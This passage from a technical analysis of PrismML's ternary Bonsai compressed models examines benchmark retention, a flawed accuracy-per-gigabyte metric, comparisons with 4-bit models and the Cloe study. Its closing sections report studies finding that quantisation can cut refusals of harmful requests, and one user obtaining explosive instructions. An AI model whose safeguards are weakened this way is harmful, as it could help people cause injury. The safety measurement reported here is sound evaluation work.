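|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 79.3 | 75.5 | 95% | 70.5 | 89% |
| 4B | 77.1 | 70.7 | 92% | 62.7 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 66.6 | 58.5 | 88% | 49.6 | 75% |

The trend here rests on only three model sizes, but Wang and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found the same trend with other conversion methods. A plausible reason is that larger models have more weights than they need, so the other weights can compensate for more of the rounding. Allowing zero as a weight value also helps smaller models more. Ternary models score 5 points higher than 1-bit models at 8B, 8 points higher at 4B and 9 points higher at 1.7B.

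The 4B model's retention figure is uncertain because about a third of its net loss comes from MuSR. The other two ternary models score slightly higher on MuSR than their bases, and even the ternary 1.7B model beats the ternary 4B model, 50.8 to 45.1. If the 4B model had matched its base on MuSR, its retention would be 94%, close to the 8B model's. The gap in retention between the 8B and 1.7B models is better supported.

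### Four tests missing from the tables

PrismML ran more tests than it put in these tables. On the card for the 4B model's MLX version, it mentions a "Full benchmark suite (10 benchmarks)" but lists only six. Bopi-bot's summary of PrismML's paper gives scores on the other four for the 1-bit 8B model. In bopi-bot's table, every score for the 1-bit model is placed one row too low. Moving them up a row makes them match the scores PrismML published, and the average of all ten is then 59.86, as it should be.

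PrismML's suite has two tests each for knowledge, instruction following, maths and coding, and its own tables include one from each pair. The losses below are for the 1-bit 8B model relative to Qwen3 8B.

| Ability | Test in PrismML's tables | Points lost | Test left out | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Redux | 17.3 | GPQA Diamond | 19.3 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 1.7 | IFBench | 7.4 |
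| Maths | GSM8K | 5.0 | MATH-500 | 18.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval+ | 8.5 | MBPP+ | 13.7 |

In all four pairs, PrismML's tables include the test on which the 1-bit model lost less. This may not be deliberate, since the tests PrismML left out are mostly harder or less well known. The effect is still considerable, as the 1-bit model's retention is 89% on the six tests and 84% on all ten. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the model scored 30, not far above guessing.

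The ternary model probably also loses more on the four unpublished tests than on the six published ones. On the published tests, its net loss is 43% of the 1-bit model's. If the same proportion holds for the other four, it would retain about 93% of the 16-bit model's score across all ten. This is a guess based on the 1-bit model's results, and PrismML could publish the actual figures if it has run the tests.

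The ternary 8B model lost only 2 points on GSM8K, but that test is now too easy to show much difference between models. All six models in the 8B table scored between 87.9 and 93.7. MATH-500 has competition problems that take more steps, and the 1-bit model lost almost four times as many points on it as on GSM8K. The ternary model's GSM8K score is therefore weak evidence that it can still do harder maths.

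### Margins of error and doubtful scores

PrismML's cards give no margins of error, but the number of questions allows a rough estimate. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks. For a model that solves 80% of them, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 164) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. It is just under 2 points for MuSR, which has 756 questions, and for IFEval, which has 541, and less than 1 point for each of the other three. For the average of all six tests, this gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, and for the difference between two models' averages about 1 point. Differences of less than about 2 points could therefore be chance. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because all the models answered the same questions.

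By this standard, the ternary 8B model is worse than Qwen3 8B, and its 2.4-point lead over RNJ is probably real. Its small gains on MuSR and IFEval could easily be luck. The 4B model's better coding score, which amounts to seven more tasks solved out of 164, could easily be luck too. Without BFCL, Olmo, Ternary Bonsai and RNJ are within 2 points of each other, too close to rank with confidence.

Different questions or reworded prompts would be more informative than rerunning the same tests. With greedy decoding and the deterministic settings that bopi-bot describes, a model should give the same answers every time.

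The estimate accounts only for chance, and some of the rivals' scores look wrong for other reasons. Ministral3 3B averages 73.2 in the 4B table, while the larger Ministral3 8B averages 71.0 in the 8B table. On MMLU-Redux, the smaller model leads by 8.6 points. A larger model from the same family would normally score higher, so an unsuitable prompt format or some other problem in PrismML's testing may have lowered the 8B version's scores. Even when every model is run with the same settings, those settings can suit some models better than others.

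PrismML has also made copying mistakes. Its card for the MLX version of the 1-bit 8B model lists Olmo at 37.1 on IFEval instead of 87.1, and Qwen3 8B at 84.2 instead of 81.5. The figures in the April table are probably correct, because only they produce the stated averages.

All six benchmarks are public, so developers may have trained on similar questions or, by accident, on the questions themselves. This affects rankings between companies more than it affects retention, because Ternary Bonsai inherits any advantage Qwen3 had. The benchmarks also leave out many common uses, such as conversations in other languages and work with very long documents. They are better for measuring how much the conversion damaged Qwen3 than for judging how well Ternary Bonsai would do a particular job.

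Most of the 16-bit models in PrismML's comparison date from 2025, and Llama 3.2 dates from 2024. By April 2026, Alibaba had already released small models from its next generation, Qwen3.5, but PrismML left them out of its tables. The choice of models affects PrismML's claim to outperform "most leading full-precision models", but not the share of Qwen3's score that Ternary Bonsai retains. In March, PrismML acknowledged that 16-bit models keep improving and said it would apply its 1-bit method to newer base models.

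## Accuracy per gigabyte and comparison with other compressed models

PrismML argues that its models deliver far more accuracy per gigabyte than others. On intelligence density, the company's own measure, the ternary 8B model scores nearly seven times as high as the 16-bit Qwen3 8B, but only about twice as high as a 4-bit version of Qwen3 8B. A 4-bit Qwen3 4B probably scores about as well as the ternary 8B model on PrismML's tests, and its file is only slightly larger.

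### How PrismML calculates intelligence density

The formula on PrismML's model cards is

density = -ln(1 - score/100) / size in GB

The score is a model's average on the six tests, so 1 - score/100 is its error rate. The ternary 8B model averages 75.5, which gives an error rate of 0.245, and -ln(0.245) is 1.41. Dividing this by the announced size of 1.75 GB gives a density of 0.80, or 0.645 using the llama.cpp file's actual size of 2.18 GB.

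PrismML's llama.cpp card lists a density of 0.645, and its MLX card lists 0.803. The MLX file is the larger of the two, so if anything its density should be lower. At the file's actual size of 2.30 GB, the density is 0.61.

The two cards for the 4B model disagree in the same way. The MLX card gives 1.426, based on the theoretical 0.86 GB, and PrismML's llama.cpp card gives 1.202. Even the lower figure is slightly too high, because it assumes a size of 1.02 GB, apparently from misreading 1,020 MiB as 1.02 GB. The file is 1.07 GB, which gives 1.15.

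A simpler measure would divide the score itself by the size. PrismML prefers the logarithm because improvements are usually harder to achieve when a model is already accurate. With the logarithm, halving the error rate always adds 0.69 to the top of the fraction, whether the score rises from 50 to 75 or from 90 to 95. PrismML also points out that this makes its own lead look smaller. By its figures, the 1-bit 8B model beats Qwen3 8B by a factor of 10.6 with the logarithm and 12.7 without it. (The first figure should be 11.0. PrismML seems to have divided two rounded densities.)

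This is a reasonable way to treat accuracy. The problems come from dividing by size.

### What the measure rewards

The ternary 8B model has 6.7 times the density of Qwen3 8B. Its smaller file alone would give a factor of 7.5, and its lower score reduces that by only 11%. Differences in density throughout PrismML's 8B table also come mostly from size, because the numerator of the density formula ranges only from 1.22 to 1.58, while the sizes range from 1.15 to 16.63 GB.

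The next table applies the formula to PrismML's six small models, using the actual sizes of the llama.cpp files.

| Model | File size | Average score | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B | 0.24 GB | 49.6 | 2.85 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 0.46 GB | 58.5 | 1.91 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 4B | 0.57 GB | 62.7 | 1.73 |
| Ternary Bonsai 4B | 1.07 GB | 70.7 | 1.15 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 1.15 GB | 70.5 | 1.06 |
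| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 75.5 | 0.65 |

Density falls with each increase in file size, so the lowest-scoring model ranks first on density and the highest-scoring model ranks last. To match the density of the 1-bit 8B model, the ternary 8B model would have to score 90, 11 points more than uncompressed Qwen3 8B. To match it at 16 bits, Qwen3 8B could get only about one answer in 36 million wrong.

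Even random guessing can produce a high density. A 1 MB program that picks answers at random would score 25 on a test with four options per question, for a density of 288. It would do worse on PrismML's six tests, most of which aren't multiple choice. But even with 25 on MMLU-Redux and zero on the other five, its density would be 43, far above that of any Bonsai model. Subtracting the score expected from guessing, as Malik and colleagues do, would reduce the random program's density to zero, but a 1 MB program that scored 1% after the correction would still have a density of 10.

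PrismML's figures for larger models include a more realistic case. On the card for Ternary Bonsai 27B, PrismML lists two conventional compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B. The 4-bit version scores 84.99 and takes up 17.6 GB, and the 2-bit version scores 72.73 and takes up 9.4 GB. The 2-bit version has the higher density, 0.199 against 0.155, although PrismML describes its loss of reasoning ability as a collapse. (The densities on this card aren't comparable with those from April. PrismML switched to base-2 logarithms, which raises every figure by 44%, and went back to a theoretical size for its own model.)

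### The best score within a memory limit

Users usually gain little from leaving memory empty on a phone or laptop, so it makes more sense to choose the highest-scoring model that fits than the one with the highest accuracy per gigabyte. By this standard, the ternary 8B model is a better choice than the 1-bit one on any device with room for both, unless the user needs the 1-bit model's extra speed or has to work with very long text.

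In March, PrismML plotted the scores of 20 models against their sizes, from 1.2 to 16.4 GB, and marked the ones that no other model beat on both score and size. The 1-bit Bonsai models scored far higher than anything else near their size, and the ternary models would too. The best 16-bit model below 2.2 GB in PrismML's tables is Qwen3 0.6B, whose score of 48.0 is 27.5 points behind the ternary 8B model.

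Few people with 2.2 GB to spare would choose a 16-bit model, though. A fair chart would include compressed versions of the rivals at their actual file sizes. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) points out that labels such as "2-bit" can understate a model's size. It reports that "2-bit" versions of Qwen3-1.7B from the company Unsloth take up 2.82 to 3.62 bits per weight, compared with 2.15 for Ternary Bonsai 1.7B.

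### How much 4-bit models lose

The main criticism of the April release was that PrismML compared its models with 16-bit versions of rival models, although most people who run such models themselves use 4-bit versions, which lose little accuracy. PrismML included a 4-bit model in its iPhone speed comparison but left 4-bit models out of its accuracy tables.

PrismML's later figures support the critics on large models. In the company's tests, the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B scored 84.99, almost the same as the 16-bit original's 85.07.

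Smaller models seem to lose somewhat more when compressed. In *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, the developer eaddario measured two popular 4-bit versions of Qwen3 8B, each 5.03 GB. One had 1.3% higher perplexity than the 16-bit model, and the other had 1.9% higher. Their averages on five multiple-choice tests were 55.3 and 54.8, compared with 54.9 at 16 bits. The perplexity figures are informative, but the multiple-choice tests hardly distinguish good versions from bad ones. A 3-bit version scored 54.4, and a 6-bit version scored 3 points higher than the original, which must be chance or a fault in the testing.

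Another reason to distrust multiple-choice tests is that they can miss damage that shows up when a model has to work through a problem. Sukthanker and Cameron made several low-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out different steps of their method. The versions' average scores on seven question-answering tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but their scores on the maths test MATH-500 ranged from 28.4 to 43.0.

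In *Qwen3-8B-W4A16-AWQ*, Rodder5 tested a 4-bit Qwen3 8B on a wider range of tasks. The table compares its losses with those PrismML reported for the ternary 8B model.

| Ability | Points lost at 4 bits | Points lost by Ternary Bonsai 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths | 3.0 (GSM8K) | 2.0 (GSM8K) |
| Coding | 4.9 (HumanEval) | 4.9 (HumanEval+) |
| Knowledge | 5.0 in science, 2.1 in humanities (MMLU) | 10.4 (MMLU-Redux) |
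| Using tools | 1.4 (own test) | 7.1 (BFCL) |

This 4-bit model lost about as much accuracy in maths and coding as the ternary one, though its file is almost three times as large. The ternary model lost much more in knowledge and tool use. The comparison is rough, because the tests and settings differ and most of the 4-bit model's losses are within the margin of error.

The loss also depends on the compression method. Rodder5 made this version with AWQ and another with GPTQ. The two had almost identical perplexities, but the GPTQ version scored about 6 points higher in coding, which would cancel the loss in the table. So "4-bit with little loss" describes good 4-bit versions, but not all of them.

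Results for 4B models are similar. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3 4B quantized.w4a16* reports that a 4-bit Qwen3 4B keeps 96% of the original's average score on a standard set of tests. LostGentoo's *Qwen3.5 4B AWQ* reports 98% for a 4-bit version of the newer Qwen3.5-4B, on multiple-choice tests with 200 questions each.

If a 4-bit Qwen3 8B keeps 98% of the original's score on PrismML's tests, it scores 77.7, which is 2.2 points more than the ternary model, and uses 2.3 times the memory. Its density is 0.30, so the ternary model's density is about 2.2 times as high, instead of 6.7 times. If the 4-bit model keeps only 95%, it scores 75.3, which is 0.2 points less than the ternary model despite the extra memory.

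Ternary Bonsai 8B performs fairly well compared with a 4-bit version of the same model. Both fit within the 6 GB limit on a 12 GB iPhone, but the ternary version leaves room for much longer texts.

Ternary models are also faster than 4-bit models, though the gain is smaller than over 16-bit ones. Wang and colleagues compared their own ternary version of Qwen3-4B with a 4-bit version in llama.cpp. The ternary version generated text 1.9 times as fast on a desktop processor and 1.4 times as fast on a powerful graphics card.

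### A smaller model at 4 bits

A harder comparison for Ternary Bonsai 8B is with 4-bit Qwen3 4B, which has half as many weights but uses about twice as many bits for each. The 4-bit file that Sukthanker and Cameron list is 2.50 GB, only 15% larger than the ternary 8B file. At 16 bits, Qwen3 4B scores 77.1 on PrismML's six tests, higher than the ternary 8B model's 75.5.

The 4-bit version has to keep 97.9% of that score to match the ternary model. It would score 74.0 at Red Hat AI's 96% and 75.6 at LostGentoo's 98%. The best guess is a tie, but these percentages come from other tests, so the estimate could be off by a few points either way.

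The two models have different strengths, however.

| Test | Ternary Bonsai 8B (2.18 GB) | Qwen3 4B at 16 bits (about 2.5 GB when stored at 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MuSR | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| GSM8K | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 77.4 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| BFCL | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Average | 75.5 | 77.1 |

The 4B model leads by 7.2 points on knowledge questions and 5 points on tool use, so it would probably still lead on both after a good conversion to 4 bits. The ternary model is slightly ahead in coding and following instructions, and the conversion might widen that lead.

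The 4-bit 4B model also has practical advantages over the ternary 8B model. Their files are nearly the same size, so they should generate text at about the same speed, but the 4B model needs only about half the calculations to process a prompt. On an M4 Pro, PrismML's ternary 4B model processes 826 prompt tokens per second and its ternary 8B model processes 455. A 4-bit 4B model should be closer to the first figure. The 4-bit model also ran in standard llama.cpp from the start, while the April ternary files need PrismML's fork.

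The same comparison favours PrismML at smaller sizes. Typical 4-bit files actually use about 5 bits per weight, so a 4-bit Qwen3 1.7B is about the size of the ternary 4B model, and a 4-bit Qwen3 0.6B is a little smaller than the ternary 1.7B model.

| Ternary model | File size | Score | Rival at 4 bits | File size | Rival's score at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 75.5 | Qwen3 4B | 2.50 GB | 77.1 |
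| Bonsai 4B | 1.07 GB | 70.7 | Qwen3 1.7B | about 1.1 GB | 66.6 |
| Bonsai 1.7B | 0.46 GB | 58.5 | Qwen3 0.6B | about 0.4 GB | 48.0 |

The ternary 4B and 1.7B models score 4 and 10 points higher than their respective rivals. The rivals' scores were measured before conversion to 4 bits, which could lower them.

This pattern follows from how Qwen3's scores rise with size. Qwen3 8B scores only 2.2 points higher than Qwen3 4B on these tests and loses 3.8 points in the ternary conversion, so its ternary version falls behind Qwen3 4B. Qwen3 4B starts 10.5 points ahead of Qwen3 1.7B and loses 6.4, while Qwen3 1.7B starts 18.6 points ahead of Qwen3 0.6B and loses 8.1. These smaller models lose more in the conversion but stay ahead because their initial leads are much larger. The comparison in the top row of the table could change on harder tests, where Qwen3 8B has a larger lead over Qwen3 4B.

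The developer ArmanJR's independent test of Ternary Bonsai against the newer Qwen3.5 models gave similar results. The ternary 8B model matched Qwen3.5-4B, and the ternary 4B model came within 2 points of it with weights 40% of the size. The ternary 1.7B model beat Qwen3.5-0.8B by 12 points.

The 40% figure implies that the Qwen3.5-4B file was about 2.7 GB, so the model must have been compressed to roughly 4 or 5 bits per weight. Critics had asked for this kind of comparison. The ternary 8B model did respectably, tying with a newer model whose file was somewhat larger, and the ternary 4B model did better for its size. The results also suggest that the 8B model has little advantage over the 4B on questions like ArmanJR's, since it can't have been more than about 2 points ahead.

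### Many coarse weights or fewer precise ones

*Variable Bit-width Quantization* (Ogilvy, 2026) cites Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's finding that 4 bits per weight gave the best balance of accuracy and size. It also cites Apple's on-device model, which averages 3.7 bits per weight and matches its uncompressed version.

Ogilvy argues that many coarse weights can still outperform fewer, finer ones if a model trains with them from the start. In one experiment, a model with 131 million weights at an average of 1.82 bits reached a perplexity of 4.2 on simple stories. A 16-bit model with 55 million weights reached 4.4 and needed 3.8 times the storage. But Ogilvy's comparison has the same weakness as PrismML's, because it uses a 16-bit model as the baseline. At 4 bits, the 55-million-weight model would take up about 28 MB, nearly the same as the larger model's 29 MB, which would leave the larger model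 with only a small advantage in perplexity.

Ogilvy doubts that a finished model can get this benefit, because its weights never adapted to low precision. But PrismML's two smaller models started as finished 16-bit models, and they still beat models with fewer parameters that take up about as much space at 4 bits. Further training may explain this. Ogilvy and vinpix both describe Bonsai as the product of quantisation-aware training, in which the weights do adapt, although PrismML hasn't published its method.

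### Long reasoning

PrismML's April scores are all for direct answers. The 8B model does far worse when it has to reason at length. Sukthanker and Cameron of Microsoft tested it alongside 16-bit Qwen3 8B on two sets of competition maths problems.

| Test | Qwen3 8B at 16 bits | Ternary Bonsai 8B | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.9 | 83.7 | 86% |
| AIME | 71.2 | 24.4 | 34% |

AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, is harder than MATH-500. The ternary model solved about a third as many AIME problems as Qwen3 8B did, and made five times as many mistakes on MATH-500.

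For difficult maths, a 4-bit Qwen3 4B appears to be a much better use of about 2.5 GB. Red Hat AI's version scored 63.9 on the 2024 AIME, down from 71.4 at 16 bits. Its settings differed from Sukthanker and Cameron's, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of almost 40 points.

One likely reason is that small errors add up over thousands of tokens. PrismML may also have focused on direct answers when it made the April models, since it seems to have tested them only that way. If its training text contained few long solutions, the models would have had little chance to relearn how to write them after the conversion.

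Sukthanker and Cameron's own results suggest that low-bit weights don't rule out long reasoning. They compressed the 14B version of Qwen3 to 3.74 GB with a mixture of ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit layers, and it scored 94.8 on MATH-500, compared with 97.5 at 16 bits. This test slightly favors their method, which uses training problems from the same collection to choose the final version. The method also starts from a larger model and produces a larger file than Ternary Bonsai 8B.

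### PrismML's comparison of July 2026

PrismML published a comparison with other compressed models when it released Ternary Bonsai 27B in July 2026. It ran 15 tests, this time letting the models reason before answering.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | File size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 54 GB | 85.07 |
| Conventional 4-bit (Q4_K_XL) | 17.6 GB | 84.99 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 7.2 GB | 80.49 |
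| Conventional 2-bit (IQ2_XXS) | 9.4 GB | 72.73 |

Ternary Bonsai scores almost 8 points higher than IQ2_XXS, the conventional version closest to it in size, and its file is about three quarters as large. PrismML says it takes up less than two thirds of the space, but that comparison uses the theoretical size of 5.9 GB instead of the actual file size.

The conventional 2-bit version does worst at long reasoning. It scored 57.5 on the 2026 AIME and 56.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 87.5 and 82.8 for Ternary Bonsai. On the knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, the 2-bit version was slightly ahead, at 88.9 against 88.1. PrismML concludes that the damage in such models can be easy to miss in casual testing, which fits Sukthanker and Cameron's findings.

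This is good evidence that PrismML's method beats conventional 2-bit compression for a 27B model. It is much weaker evidence about the April models, partly because larger models tend to lose less accuracy when compressed.

A 4-bit 27B model takes up 17.6 GB, too much for a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but the ternary version fits. A 4-bit 8B model, by contrast, takes up only 5 GB and already runs on most laptops and some phones.

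PrismML also compared its 27B model only with versions of models that have at least as many weights. A 4-bit model with about 11 or 12 billion weights would take up 7.2 GB, and including one would have shown whether ternary weights are the best use of that much memory. In the same kind of comparison, Ternary Bonsai 8B roughly ties on PrismML's tests and loses on AIME.

The AIME scores are the clearest sign that the July results don't carry over to the 8B model. Ternary Bonsai 27B kept 94% of its base model's score on the 2026 AIME, while Ternary Bonsai 8B kept 34% in Sukthanker and Cameron's test. The difference could come from model size, changes to PrismML's method between April and July, or more focus on reasoning in training.

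## Effects on factual knowledge, reliability and refusals

Ternary Bonsai 8B keeps 95% of its base model's average score, but in PrismML's results it lost more on exam questions than on school arithmetic. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the conversion also changed how the models respond to harmful requests.

### Facts and practised procedures

A plausible reason that facts suffer most is that the model has to get them from its weights. A question about the year of a treaty, for example, contains no clue to the answer. If the treaty came up only a few times in training, the answer may depend on small differences between weights, which rounding removes. An arithmetic problem contains its own numbers, and the model needs only a few operations, which it learned from a huge number of examples. Many weights probably contribute to these operations, so errors in some of them do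 less harm.

PrismML's scores allow a first test of this hypothesis. The table shows how the number of wrong answers changed from each base model to its ternary version.

| Ternary model | Wrong answers on knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux) | Wrong answers in school arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| 27B (July 2026) | 1.8 times as many | 0.8 times as many |
| 8B | 1.6 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
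| 4B | 1.5 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| 1.7B | 1.4 times as many | 1.5 times as many |

The three larger models fit the hypothesis, but the 1.7B model doesn't. Its base model was also the weakest at arithmetic. The larger models may have kept their arithmetic ability because the problems were easy for them.

The 27B results also suggest that the ternary model's losses depend more on a task's difficulty than on its type. According to PrismML, the 16-bit 27B model scored about 93 on both MMLU-Redux, which tests knowledge, and the 2026 AIME, a maths competition. The ternary version scored 5.4 points lower on MMLU-Redux and 5.8 lower on AIME, though the comparison is rough because AIME has few problems. It also lost 7 points on MuSR, which supplies the facts in a story, and 9.5 on IFBench, which tests instruction following.

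The compression method matters too. The conventional 2-bit version of the same 27B model kept slightly more knowledge than Ternary Bonsai but lost over a third of its AIME score. PrismML's training may explain the difference, though this is only a guess. Training can restore a skill such as working through a maths problem, but no practical amount of text could cover every fact stored in the base model.

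### The Cloe study

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) examines which abilities survive ternary conversion in Cloe, a small model the three researchers made before converting Qwen3-8B. They made Cloe by giving Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 752 million weights, quantisation-aware training on 72.4 million tokens.

All 186 weight matrices that the researchers targeted in Cloe became ternary. The embeddings, about a third of the model, stayed at 16 bits, so the whole model averages 6.47 bits per weight. To check that Cloe depended on its ternary weights, the researchers switched it to the higher-precision weights left over from training, and it produced gibberish.

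They then ran 29 benchmarks and counted an ability as demonstrated only if Cloe clearly beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer. Cloe met this standard on ten. In the table, the baseline is the better of those two strategies. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the original model's lead over the baseline Cloe kept.

| Test | Ability | Baseline | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Cloe | Share of score kept | Share of lead kept |
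|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | Easy science | 15.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 84% | 73% |
| SciQ | Easy science | 27.0 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 83% | 71% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 23.7 | 39.7 | 34.0 | 86% | 64% |
| RACE | Reading | 28.0 | 38.3 | 34.0 | 89% | 58% |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 50.7 | 69.0 | 60.7 | 88% | 55% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 28.0 | 47.3 | 37.3 | 79% | 48% |
| SWAG | Common sense | 28.0 | 59.3 | 42.0 | 71% | 45% |
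| ARC-Easy | Easy science | 30.3 | 55.7 | 38.7 | 69% | 33% |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative reviews | 51.7 | 88.0 | 59.3 | 67% | 21% |
| AG News | Topics of news items | 29.3 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 55% | 18% |

Malik and colleagues report that Cloe kept 77.1% of the original's performance on these tests. That figure is generous because it includes points that a trivial strategy would also earn, and without them the average falls to about 49%. It also leaves out the tests on which Cloe did worst, because the average covers only tests that Cloe passed. The researchers acknowledge that the figure covers only a selected set of tests.

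The results give little support to a simple split between facts and procedures. Cloe kept most of its lead on two tests of easy science facts, but lost most of it when sorting news by topic and reviews by sentiment, which require hardly any stored facts. On the harder science questions in ARC-Challenge, the score fell from 38.5 to 27.1, no better than the baseline. The study can't show whether arithmetic is more robust, because even the original Qwen3.5-0.8B solved only 4% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 2% for Cloe.

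General text prediction also got much worse. Perplexity was 3.1 times as high as the original's on WikiText-2 and 12.1 times as high on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

### The misleading MMLU score

Cloe first scored 22.97% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had asked it to name the letter of the right answer, and it chose "A" on 13,852 of 14,042 questions (98.6%), so its score mostly reflected how often A was correct.

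A model that always answers "A" might know nothing about the subject, or it might know the answer but have lost the ability to match it to a letter. Its score would be the same in both cases. Always giving the same answer can also make a bad model look good. Cloe did this on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and scored 69.7%.

Malik and colleagues switched to comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the full text of each answer, adjusted for length. This removed the problem with letters but created a new one on MMLU, where the original model's score fell from 44.7% by letters to 27.0%, close to Cloe's 27.3%. Anyone who saw only the new scores could conclude that the conversion had done no harm.

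They therefore trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the correct answer from the numbers in each model's last layer. They trained it on 8,000 questions and tested it on all 14,042. It found the right answer 43.8% of the time for the original model but only 26.2% for Cloe, barely above guessing. This suggests that Cloe lacked the knowledge rather than just the ability to express it. Further training on example instructions made Cloe use all four answer letters more often, but the score for its own answers rose only to 24.3%.

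The probe doesn't quite prove that Cloe lost the facts, because it uses only the last layer and can detect only information in a simple form. MMLU questions also require the model to understand the question and compare the options, so failing at either could have the same effect as a missing fact.

### What fine-tuning restored

Cloe could still learn specific tasks. After fine-tuning on film reviews, its accuracy on SST-2 rose from 61.9% to 89.8%, which was 95.6% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. On XSum, a summarisation test, its score for overlap with human-written summaries rose from 11.1 to 19.0, which was 79.4% of the original's score and about 2.4 times the score from copying the first sentence of each article.

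Malik and colleagues conclude that a ternary model can be a useful starting point for specialised applications even after losing much of its general knowledge. They note that the internal states of the fine-tuned Cloe vary in as many independent directions as the original's, so the conversion didn't reduce them to a few patterns. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results, because random noise also varies in many directions.

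The fine-tuning results are encouraging but limited to two tasks and a single run. Telling positive from negative reviews is also an easy task that much simpler programs can learn from examples. The experiments don't show that fine-tuning restores lost knowledge. For a task that depends on facts, supplying them in the prompt would be safer.

### How far the results apply to Bonsai

Cloe shows what a ternary conversion can destroy, but it is a poor guide to how much PrismML's conversion destroyed. Ternary Bonsai 8B has eleven times as many weights, and larger models usually lose less. Cloe was also trained on relatively few tokens. Tequila, an earlier ternary method, used 10 billion, about 140 times as many. Malik and colleagues tried only one amount of training, so they can't tell how much of the damage was due to ternary weights and how much to too little training. They suggest repeating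 the conversion with 20 million and 200 million tokens to find out.

PrismML's scores confirm that Bonsai retains much more of its performance than Cloe. On MMLU-Redux, the 8B model keeps 82% of the points above guessing, and even the 1.7B model keeps 67%. The same calculation on the probe's results gives 6% for Cloe. The tests differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Bonsai also does better even though its embeddings are ternary and Cloe's are not.

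The scoring problem applies more directly, because it can affect any multiple-choice test of a low-bit model. Bonsai's scores are too high for a model that always picks the same letter, but a milder preference for one letter could still lower them somewhat. PrismML hasn't published how often its models chose each letter.

### Reports from users

Early users of Bonsai reported that it made up facts and repeated itself. One user said it made up a function in a programming library and kept using it after being corrected. These anecdotes fit the drop in knowledge scores, but other small language models, including 16-bit ones, make the same mistakes, and users tend to report the failures that surprised them. PrismML's benchmarks don't measure how often the models make things up. MMLU-Redux always includes the right answer among its options, and an answer of "I don't know" earns no credit.

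Repetition can also come from the settings used to run the model. Always picking the most likely token tends to trap a model in loops. Even PrismML's recommended settings for the 1-bit 8B model turn off the repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words. When a user reports repetition without giving the settings, the problem may come from the software as much as from the model.

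Other complaints concern behaviour that Bonsai probably inherited from Qwen3. Like Qwen3, Bonsai evades some questions on Chinese political topics. A successful conversion preserves a base model's behaviour as well as its abilities, and distillation trains the new model to copy both. Bonsai's outdated knowledge probably also comes from Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025. Ternary Bonsai's knowledge was therefore at least a year old at its release, unless PrismML's training added newer text.

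One user also got instructions for making an explosive. Without the same test on Qwen3, this doesn't show that compression weakened refusals.

### Studies of quantisation and refusals

Researchers have compared refusals before and after quantisation in other models. The most careful of these studies is Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). Kaya set the main tests and rules of analysis before collecting the data, then compared 4-bit versions of three chat models with their 16-bit originals in two situations. In the first, Kaya supplied a cooperative opening to a reply to a harmful request, and the model had to continue it. In the second, the model received disguised harmful requests and wrote the whole reply itself.

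| Model | Change in compliance with a supplied opening | Change in compliance with disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.2 points more | 2.3 points less |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 10.3 points less |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 points less | 3.8 points more |

Only the 6.2-point and 10.3-point changes are statistically significant, and they go in opposite directions, so quantisation didn't consistently make the models less safe. The 4-bit Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so quantisation didn't make it better at recognising harm.

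Kaya then tested whether any errors of the same size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors appeared to push behaviour the other way, and doubling them made the changes larger. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs between compressed versions. A popular 4-bit format in llama.cpp, Q4_K_M, caused no significant change in either of the two affected models.

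In the study's first test, even 8-bit versions, which had the same overall rates as the originals, got a different verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A difference between one reply from Bonsai and one from Qwen3 is therefore poor evidence of a difference between the models.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found larger losses after testing 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of ordinary text stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine used the 4-bit methods AWQ or GPTQ. Another was a 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusal rate fell by 12 points. These findings did not change when a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 replies.

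The largest losses were in Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Its text-quality score also rose by more than 8 points. Rounding shouldn't improve a model that much, so some other difference in the test set-up may have contributed to these results. The text-quality score is also a weak test of ability, because it only compares wording and meaning with reference texts.

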